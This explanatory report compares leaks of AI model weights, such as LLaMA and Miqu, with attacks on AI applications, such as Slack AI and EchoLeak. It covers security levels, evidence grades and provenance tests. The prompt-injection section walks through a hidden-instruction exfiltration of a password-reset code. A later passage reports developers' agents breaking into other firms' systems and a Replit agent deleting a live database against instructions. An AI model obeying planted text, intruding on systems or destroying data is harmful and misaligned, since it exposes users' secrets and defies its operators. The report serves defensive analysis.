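# Leaked model weights and exploited AI applications: what the two public records show

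## The two kinds of failure, and what counts as a case

Two kinds of AI security failure have left a public record. One is the leak of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The other is the exploitation of an AI application, a product built around a model that has its own data access, tools, permissions and interface.

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum. Anyone could then download the files, and Meta could not take them back.

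Slack AI, the assistant inside the workplace messaging service Slack, failed differently. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could post a message in a public channel that made the assistant reveal secrets from a private channel the attacker could not open. The attack worked entirely through text that the assistant read, without taking the model's weights.

### What possession of the weights allows

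Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), an American research organisation's study of how to protect such models from theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training produces a set of files, terabytes in size for the largest models.

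Running the model costs very little by comparison. A program passes the input through the weights, layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). According to RAND, whoever holds the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money that reportedly trained GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

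The holder also escapes supervision. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers sees every request, can refuse some of them and can close an account. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people who run openly released models on their own hardware are harder to monitor for misuse. The same is true of people who run a stolen copy. The holder can also train the model further, which adapts it to new tasks and can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a frontier model's weight file as an immediate, deployable capability that needs no further research.

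A weight leak happens when a copy of a model's weights reaches people whom the developer did not authorise, whether through theft, a recipient's breach of terms or an accident. This definition does not depend on how the file is distributed. LLaMA leaked, and copies spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Mixtral 8x7B did not leak, because its French developer, Mistral, used the same protocol to publish it on purpose. A person's right to hold a file does not include a right to pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an insider who hands material to an outsider as acting without authorisation, even if the insider's own access was legitimate.

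### How planted text takes over an assistant

A workplace assistant has to answer from documents that were not in its model's training data, so the application retrieves them when an employee asks a question. It searches the messages, files and emails that the employee has permission to open, picks the passages that look most relevant, and combines them with the developer's standing instructions and the question into one long text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens and produces the answer by continuing the sequence.

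Nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat one stretch as an order and another as material. Ordinary software solved a similar problem long ago. A database query can have a slot for a customer's name, and the database treats whatever is in the slot as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such slot, but developers can put markers around the fetched passages and train the model to disregard orders between them, which reduces the number of successful attacks. However, the model has learned that boundary from examples, and an attacker can keep trying wordings until one gets through. Legitimate tasks also blur the boundary, since an employee who asks for the to-do items in an email wants the model to take the email's requests seriously.

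Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker plants instructions in content that an AI application will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report attacks on AI agents, points out that an indirect attacker doesn't need to control the system directly or tamper with its training data, because the poisoned text takes effect while the system is in use.

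Suppose an attacker, posing as a supplier, emails a firm and hides an instruction in white text on a white background. It tells any assistant that reads it to find the latest password-reset message and append the code to a certain web address. Weeks later, an employee asks the assistant about the supplier. The search finds the email, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the answer includes a link containing the code. The attacker could not have opened the mailbox, but can in effect use the employee's permissions because the assistant searches with them.

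Exfiltration is moving data out to someone who is not entitled to it. In the example above, the code leaves the firm when the employee clicks the link. If the application instead loads the address on its own, for example because the address is presented as that of a picture, the attack is zero-click, meaning that the data goes out without any click or other deliberate step by the victim. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in June 2025, was zero-click in this sense. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, notes that somebody still had to ask Copilot a question before it fetched the malicious email.

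An agent is an AI application that uses tools to take actions such as sending mail or running code. An injected instruction can therefore make it delete files or send messages as well as leak text.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's 2024 study. The study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights belonging to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Its team interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover.

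The team listed a vector if it found a successful use in a real attack on some digital system. If it found no public example, it still included the vector when most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or when several of them testified to uses that had stayed secret. The list therefore rests mainly on thefts of things other than model weights, such as bank records, passwords and state secrets, and RAND says that real-world examples of the AI-specific vectors were scarce.

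The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, and each security level corresponds to one of those classes. The class definitions give rough figures for the people, time and money an attacker has, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused them unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Upper scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
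| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state resources |

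Each level adds measures to those of the level below. RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says only that somebody could plausibly claim this of an SL5 system, and it judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale records informed judgement, and nobody has tested it against a series of actual weight thefts, since hardly any are public.

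RAND also covers only the security of weights. It leaves out prompt injection unless the injection leads to running code, because it considers other injections unlikely to form part of a weight theft. A developer could therefore meet every SL5 requirement for its weights and still sell an assistant that leaks a customer's private messages to strangers. The two kinds of failure overlap in one category, which RAND lists as "prompt-triggered code execution". Its example is MathGPT, a small application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code and then ran the code. An attacker got the model to write a program that exposed the application's environment variables, where software often stores passwords. At a frontier developer, a similar flaw could be a first step towards stealing the weights.

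### Vulnerabilities, incidents and grades of evidence

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An incident is an event that affected a real system or person. Press reports often conflate the two. The distinction matters more than usual in AI security because researchers find many of the flaws before any criminal is known to have used them. Pustozerova and colleagues write that the field has a large academic literature but relatively few documented real-world attacks.

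A CVE number does not show which of the two a case is. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each known software weakness an identifier so that vendors and customers can track the repair. EchoLeak has one (CVE-2025-32711), but the entry establishes only that the weakness existed in Copilot.

Four evidence grades refine the distinction. The lowest, *claimed*, applies when somebody asserts a leak or an attack that outsiders cannot check. For example, a seller on a criminal forum might offer a company's weights without showing a file. Kumar and colleagues had the same problem with agents, and left 52 leads out of their registry because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

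A case is *demonstrated* when researchers have made the attack work on the real product, with themselves or a consenting party as the victim. EchoLeak is one such case. The paper describing it calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in the sense that Copilot is a widely used product, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer and so coded it as demonstrated.

*Exploited* means that the attack worked against a target who had not agreed to it, but no loss has been proven. Research can also receive this grade if the researchers fail to get consent. In a 2026 demonstration in the registry, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had never agreed to take part, and the documented consequence is that the code ran. An attempt that a defence stopped does not reach this grade, because the defence did not fail. It counts as a near miss, which may still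 teach a good deal about defences.

The highest category is *loss confirmed*, which applies when the owner or a court has established what got out, or when it is clear from the stolen material itself. LLaMA clearly qualifies because anyone could download the files and run them.

Leaks posted in public usually get the top grade immediately because the posted file is proof of the leak. A spy service that copies weights and keeps quiet leaves no such proof, and a secret leaked through a workplace assistant may leave a trace only in the victim's own logs, or no trace at all. A low grade is therefore weak evidence that little happened.

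Each event counts as one case, however many articles describe it or victims it has. A flaw that researchers publish and criminals later use remains one case and moves up to the higher grade. Kumar and colleagues instead open a second record when the later attack has its own source and its own question of harm. That makes sense for a catalogue of events, but it would count one weakness twice in a comparison of where protections fail.

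### The hard cases

A case counts as a weight leak because of what was taken, and as an application case because of how the attack worked. If an intruder uses a stolen password to copy a model's weights, that is a weight leak. If the same password opens a store of customers' chat logs, it is an ordinary data breach and belongs on neither list. Defining application cases by the method of attack makes that record smaller than it might be, but the alternative is worse, because every breach at any company with a chatbot would count as an AI security failure.

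Distillation, the most contested of the borderline cases, does not count as a weight leak and needs its own record. It means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. A distiller sends questions through the same service that paying customers use and doesn't have to breach any safeguard around the stored weights. The result is a different model that resembles the original to some degree, and the distiller must still pay to train it. RAND includes distillation among the 38 vectors, which is reasonable for a defender because the abilities get out either way.

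Model extraction, a related technique, is an attempt to calculate a model's weights from its answers. A full extraction would count as a leak because it would give the weights to unauthorized people, but the results so far are partial. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary access to several OpenAI models to recover their embedding matrices, which translate between tokens and numbers. Nobody can run a model from these matrices alone, so recovering them doesn't count as a leak.

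The list of weight leaks also excludes theft of source code or trade secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the best reason, which is that a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file can be used at once. With those resources, the method can improve every model the thief later builds, which in some respects makes it more valuable than any single model. Methods and weights also leak by different routes. Someone can reveal a training method in conversation, and the 2026 study covers know-how with 44 attack vectors and a separate five-level scale. Such thefts are still relevant as evidence, because an employee who took the code may also have been able to reach the weights.

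Weights posted shortly before a planned open release count as a case, because the developer had not yet authorised the copy and the control that should have held it back failed. RAND notes that guarding particular copies is pointless once a developer has published a model, so the harm is limited to the few days or weeks that early recipients gain. These cases are flagged, and any total should be given both with and without them.

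An ordinary software flaw in an AI product counts only if the model has a part in the attack. A workable test is whether the attack would still succeed if a fixed, conventional program replaced the model. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through a storage token that granted more access than intended. RAND lists the episode as a misconfiguration, but it does not count here because it would have happened the same way without AI. MathGPT counts because the attacker had to get a model to write the harmful program. The test does not settle every case. Many attacks combine an injection with a conventional weakness, and those count if the injection was necessary to the attack.

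The newest difficulty comes from developers' own agents. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its models as well. Pustozerova and colleagues don't class such events as security incidents, because security protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, and here the AI system was the threat to outsiders. This comparison excludes them too, because the failure was in the developer's control over its own agent. But if a runaway agent copied another developer's weights or planted instructions in another company's assistant, the victim's loss would count, because neither definition depends on who the attacker is.

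For the same reason, accidents in which an agent does damage with no attacker involved don't count as cases. For example, Kumar and colleagues record that a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

### How the rules move the count

Four cases are enough to show the effect. LLaMA and Miqu are cases of leaked weights. Miqu is a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, and the company's chief executive confirmed the leak. Slack AI and EchoLeak are application cases, both graded "demonstrated". Suppose, for illustration, that a developer also accuses three rivals of distilling its model but offers no proof.

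| Rule | Weight leaks | Application cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every grade counts, distillation does not | 2 | 2 |
| Only exploited or confirmed cases count | 2 | 0 |
| Every grade counts, and distillation is weight theft | 5 | 2 |

The facts are the same in every row, but the first rule gives a tie, the second makes applications look safe, and the third makes weights look much less secure than applications, based on three accusations that nobody has checked.

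The share of harmful cases in a real catalogue also depends on what counts as a case. Kumar and colleagues started their registry with 602 candidate reports and had 487 records after merging duplicates. A generative AI system itself acted in 336 of these records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. The share rises to 33% if one also counts robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that do not generate text. It is 38% for the whole catalogue, which includes cases where the AI was the target or where a person acted on its output. The Replit rule excludes the 92 failures that had no attacker, which leaves 395 records, of which 97 (about 25%) involved realised harm.

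Most of this movement comes from how events reach the public. Vendor disclosures and research demonstrations supply 285 of the 487 records but only five of the harmful ones. Kumar and colleagues say that their percentages describe the collection, not the risk of using an agent. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. That is a reason to check their coding decisions, though their caveat about the collection makes their own numbers less alarming.

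Whatever rules are used to count cases, turning a count into a rate requires a figure for exposure, which is the number of systems, or system-years, in which a failure could have occurred. Kumar and colleagues have no such figure for agents. This matters a great deal because the two populations differ so much in size. Two leaks among a dozen frontier developers and two flaws among many thousands of deployed assistants would be equal counts but very different rates.

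## Models whose weights leaked

Three developers have said that their model weights leaked. The models were an image model from the subscription service NovelAI (2022), Meta's LLaMA (2023) and Mistral's Miqu (2024). The evidence for two other leaks is weaker, and in both cases the developer was about to publish the model anyway.

| Date | Model | How the copy got out | Evidence grade | At the frontier? |
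|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image model | Reported break-in | Loss confirmed | No, a specialised version of an openly released model |
| March 2023 | LLaMA | Probably through an approved recipient | Loss confirmed | Near it, until GPT-4 came out later that month |
| July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | Unknown, but outside testers had copies | Claimed, before a planned release | Its developer's most advanced image model |
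| January 2024 | Miqu | Employee of a customer | Loss confirmed | No, an older model, weaker than GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Possibly a repository left public | Claimed, before a planned release | Yes |

Of the three confirmed leaks, only NovelAI's reportedly began with an intrusion. Mistral's weights, and probably Meta's, leaked from copies the companies had given to outsiders.

### LLaMA

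Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Under the access terms quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta would decide "on a case-by-case basis" about applicants from universities, industry laboratories, government and civil society, and the licence covered only noncommercial research. Approved applicants received the model's files and could copy them.

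It is unclear how carefully Meta checked the applicants. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited numerous Reddit comments that Meta gave access without much questioning. Three months after the leak, two US senators were still asking the company how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria.

A BitTorrent link appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan on 3 March, one week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Accounts of what the download contained differ. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reported that a user called "llamanon" had posted the smallest and largest models, whereas *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a link to the entire package. Both accounts include the largest model, which has 65 billion weights.

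Someone also filed a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) asking Meta to add a torrent link to its LLaMA page on the code-hosting site GitHub. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported the request while it was still open. Visitors to the project could find the link in the request whether or not Meta accepted the change.

Press reports at the time did not identify the leaker. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, reasoned that it was most likely someone with early access, since only such people had the files. Meta's statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" would also fit someone who obtained access under false pretences, and neither explanation requires a break-in at Meta.

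In its statement to Vice, Meta did not deny that the leaked files were real, and it treated them as its property in its takedown requests. Users had uploaded copies to Hugging Face. A staff member posting as osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked the site to remove one of these pages, and invited both Meta and the page's owner to argue the matter in public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

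In a later request, on 20 March, a firm called OpSec Online sent GitHub a notice on behalf of Meta (2023) against llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. OpSec alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The project's author, a programmer who goes by shawwn, had told The Verge two weeks earlier that he downloaded LLaMA from Facebook, not from 4chan. If so, the torrent was not the only way copies spread.

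The takedowns could only make LLaMA harder to find on respectable sites. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that this was the worst position to be in, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would nevertheless not end its practice of open research.

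*Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks Meta had tested, and Google's much larger PaLM on all but two. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. OpenAI released GPT-4 later in March, but only as a service.

Users soon had LLaMA running on modest hardware. One ran the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Those weights take up 130 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so the user presumably compressed them. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University trained LLaMA further to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. A software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, turned it into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech.

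Not all of this resulted from the leak. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, and the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Some of the same projects would have appeared even if every recipient had kept to the licence. The leak also gave access to people whom Meta had rejected or who had never applied, and nobody has counted them.

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread. They asked what safeguards had accompanied the release and what Meta had done to track the copies. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers query the model on Meta's own servers without giving them the weights. Six weeks later Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many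 commercial uses, and largely stopped trying to select who received them.

### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. No company claimed the model. Users then tried to work out whose it was, according to VentureBeat.

One clue was the prompt format, the arrangement of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. The page specified the same format as Mistral's models. The name was another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at the bank JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The test scores also seemed too good for an amateur's work. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of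 the first tests that users ran. It beat the company's stronger Mistral Medium in some of those tests, and every model except GPT-4 in one.

These clues pointed to Mistral but proved little. Anyone can copy a prompt format or invent a suggestive name, and a high score shows only that a capable team did the training. The clues also could not show whether the model had leaked or been released as a publicity stunt. Mistral often released models with little explanation, and some users suspected that it had posted this one itself.

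Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days in a post on X. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, so that it could start working with a few selected customers. The training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

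Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller but the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at four bits. Users soon converted Miqu back to a 16-bit format, which makes further training easier. The conversion can't restore the precision lost in quantisation, so Mistral still had the only full-precision copy. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, several users asked Mensch to publish the original 16-bit weights.

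That discussion was Mistral's most visible response. Mensch had apparently opened it as a pull request on the leaked model's page, jokingly proposing that the poster credit Mistral. He did not ask for the files to be taken down, and The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to remove them. Most commenters were delighted. One objected angrily that this was a stolen, early-access model, which Mistral might have had good reasons to hold back, and that people were now responding to the company's patience by demanding more.

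Mistral could joke about its leak more easily than Meta could have, because it had already made what Mensch called good progress since training the model, and its reputation rested partly on giving models away. Only a few customers had lawful copies, which must have narrowed the search for the leaker. But Mensch is the only source for the account of the employee, and his post did not name the person or the firm.

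### NovelAI's image model

The earliest and least known of the confirmed leaks involved NovelAI, a paid AI story-writing service that belongs to the American company Anlatan. In October 2022 NovelAI added an image generator, a version of the openly released Stable Diffusion that Anlatan had trained further on anime-style illustrations. Customers used the generator through a website, so Anlatan didn't need to give anyone the weights. A few days after the launch, intruders reportedly broke in and took its code.

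The best evidence that a model also leaked is a takedown notice that Anlatan (2022) sent to GitHub, which published it at the end of November. According to the notice, a user's project linked to downloads of Anlatan's "leaked proprietary software" and included parts of the code that ran its service. Anlatan added that it had twice caught the same user distributing its "model and development code". It asked GitHub to remove the project and 23 copies that other users had made, and GitHub first gave some or all of the owners a chance to make changes.

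The notice establishes the loss but not how the first copy left the company. Anlatan wrote that the original code was in a private repository that the user was not authorised to enter. The user may have broken in, or may have downloaded what an intruder had already posted.

The model was far from the frontier. Anyone could already download the Stable Diffusion weights that Anlatan had started from, so the leak exposed the results of Anlatan's extra training. The loss was still serious for a small company that sold access to those results, and almost two months later Anlatan was still chasing copies.

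### Leaks reported just before a release

In the summer of 2023, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, announced the image model SDXL 0.9. It made the weights available for research immediately and planned an open release for mid-July. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* set the terms for recipients under the heading "Researcher Early Access".

Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, recorded what happened next in a guide that it kept updating. Early on, it reported that some testers and community creators already had the model and that it had leaked to torrent sites. Civitai had a copy but would not open it to users until Stability gave permission. By 9 July Stability had quietly made the download available to everyone, with restrictions. Two days later applicants again needed approval, but Stability approved them all, so the leak no longer mattered to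 anyone who wanted the file. Civitai then struck out the passage about it.

Since Civitai had the model, it was well placed to recognise a leaked copy. But its guide includes no file comparison and no statement from Stability, so the leak remains unconfirmed.

Llama 3.1 405B followed the same pattern a year later. On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released the model, GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that it had "allegedly" leaked the day before on Hugging Face and 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* put the download at about 764 gigabytes. A Hugging Face repository had appeared and then vanished, apparently because its owner had failed to make it private in time. This explanation, which would make the leak an accident, is a secondary source's guess.

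The reported size is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the file contains the model's weights, since anyone can fill a file of that size with random data. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 billion bytes, or about 754 gigabytes in the binary units that many computers use. The reported figure is about 1% higher.

Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in the table that was clearly at the frontier. Meta called it the first open model at that level, and Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, agreed that its test scores were competitive with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page in the database of the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks it third among the 67 models tracked at the time of its release. The leak, if there was one, came only about a day before the official download, so it provides very little evidence of how well developers guard a frontier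 model that they mean to keep private.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026 that did not involve weights

Miqu appears to be the most recent weight leak that a developer has confirmed, though a less prominent one could easily have gone unnoticed. Later headlines about leaked AI may not refer to a confirmed leak of weights.

Anthropic accounts for three of them, all in the spring of 2026. In March a faulty default setting in its publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of a model called Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes texts about the model and doesn't suggest that the model's files were exposed. Shortly afterwards, the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, leaked. The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation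 that an employee made a mistake in packaging a release. This code runs the tool around the model and doesn't contain the model's weights.

In the third episode, in April, a group from a private Discord channel began using Mythos, which Anthropic had opened only to selected partners. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed the model's network location from the pattern of earlier releases and then used a contractor employee's access rights. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of a direct intrusion into its main internal systems. The group could send requests to the model, but there is no report that it copied the weights.

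Suno, an AI music company, suffered an intrusion in November 2025. In Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the company says the incident "primarily" involved outdated source code. Other material may also have been involved, but nobody has shown that it included model weights.

### How to judge a claimed leak

Anyone can post a file named after a sought-after model, and the fake may be dangerous. While people were looking for SDXL, Civitai warned of malicious files disguised as the model and advised against opening suspicious .ckpt files, which can run hidden code on the computer that loads them.

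The most direct way to check a leaked file is to compare its hash with that of an authorised copy. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different string. If the hashes match, the files are for all practical purposes identical. Many approved researchers could have done this for LLaMA, but only Mistral and its early customers could have done it for Miqu. A mismatch for Miqu would have meant little, because quantising or converting a model rewrites the whole file without making it a different model in any important sense.

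Statistical tests on the weights can detect that one model was derived from another despite such changes. Two networks trained separately start from different random numbers, so a unit in one has no special relationship to the unit in the same position in the other. When a model is made by further training a copy of another, the weights shift, but its units usually still correspond to those of the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this to calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least this strong if the two models had been trained independently.

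The researchers ran their tests on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, including 12 further-trained versions of Llama 2 and nine models with independent origins. They obtained extremely small p-values for all 69 pairs of related models. One of the further-trained versions, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself, and the tests still detected that it came from Llama 2.

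The same paper confirmed that Miqu descends from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is independent support for one part of Mensch's account. It doesn't show that Mistral made the model, because Meta had published Llama 2 and anyone with enough chips could have trained it further. A tester would need to compare Miqu with Mistral's own copy to establish that Mistral made it.

When investigators have no file to examine, for example when a company offers a service that seems to run on somebody else's model, they can compare the models' behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs only the ability to send a model questions. It measures how close the suspect's answers are to those of the supposed parent and to those of unrelated models. A descendant's answers are typically closer to its true parent's, but exceptions could lead to a damaging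 false accusation of theft. Distillation can also make models behave alike, so a match does not prove a leak.

A developer can also use its record of the order of its training data to check whether a suspect model descends from its own. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. If a suspect model predicts passages better the later they came in the developer's training run, it probably descends from that run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) turns this into an exact test. The test requires either a great deal of output from the suspect model or the training of several extra models for comparison. Outsiders can't repeat it unless the developer discloses part of its training record, although the paper suggests that the order of the Wikipedia articles alone might be enough.

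Watermarks can show which recipient's copy leaked. A developer slightly alters each customer's copy without affecting its performance, then looks for the alteration in the leaked file. Mensch said that Miqu carried a watermark. His confidence about the source would make sense if Mistral had read it, but he did not say that this was how the company knew. One commenter on Hugging Face wondered whether the leaker had destroyed the watermark by quantising the file. Another replied that Mistral had sent its partners a quantised version, in which case the leaker might not have changed anything.

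Every confirmed case so far rests on the developer's statement. That statement is good evidence that the files are real, since a company gains little by claiming a stranger's model as its own. Takedown notices are nearly as good, but they prove less than their legal language suggests. In its notice for Meta, OpSec stated under penalty of perjury only that it was authorized to act for the owner, and described the infringement itself as a "good faith belief". A developer's account of how the weights leaked deserves more caution than its confirmation that they did, because blaming a customer's employee, or people who evaded an approval process, is less embarrassing than admitting to an intrusion, and outsiders have been unable to check either story.

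## Espionage, insiders and copying through outputs: evidence short of a weight leak

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a spy or hostile outsider stole the closed weights of a frontier developer's model. In a report on US congressman Ro Khanna's letters of 30 September 2026 to AI companies, Reuters noted that few such cases are known. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks don't count as thefts of this kind, because both apparently came from copies the developers had shared.

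The public record does contain thefts, alleged thefts and break-ins in which something other than weights got out.

| Case | What got out | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Files on AI chips and supercomputers | Loss confirmed, with an appeal pending |
| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | Staff messages, reportedly with details about GPT-4 | Exploited |
| Partial extraction of OpenAI models, 2024 | One layer of two small, old models | Demonstrated |
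| Hacktron AI's break-in at OpenAI, July 2026 | Access to staff accounts and shared code | Exploited, unless OpenAI had agreed to it |
| Distillation campaigns, 2026 | Models' answers and some hidden reasoning | Exploited on OpenAI's word; claimed as to who was responsible |
| Recording device at OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Allegedly, recordings of meetings | Claimed, awaiting trial |
| Cathedral Systems' break-in at Anthropic, October 2026 | Business contacts and account records | Loss confirmed for these, claimed for staff discussions |
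| Jacob Coxon's statement about spies, 2026 | Nothing specific | Claimed |

### Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the dates from the original indictment. Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

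The files Ding took described Google's own AI chips, a networking component for its supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors did not list any model weights. Ding took knowledge of how to build the computing systems that train models, and was trying to use it. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023. A Zhisuan document proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and then develop a version suited to Chinese conditions.

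In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Ding (*Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). By his trial in January 2026, he faced seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and the jury convicted him on all fourteen. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that no rational jury could have found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that Ding knew or intended at the time of the uploads that the Chinese government would benefit.

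The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. The government can sanction a company without proving Ding's intent to a jury, so the sanctions don't restore the espionage convictions.

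The court's findings make this the strongest evidence that an insider at a leading AI company can take valuable material. Ding did not have to break in, and he spread his uploads over almost a year. The same method might not work for weights, because those of the largest models fill terabytes, and a transfer of that size from an employee's account would probably be easier to notice than a thousand documents.

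### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September he plugged a hidden recorder into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. In a court memorandum cited in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they wrote that he had modified the device to exchange no data with the television and had encrypted the memory card that stored the audio.

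The memorandum also describes frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan agreed but said he would wait until he had received his OpenAI shares. Agents arrested him three days before he was due to leave for Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), the indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, but not with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage. He has pleaded not guilty.

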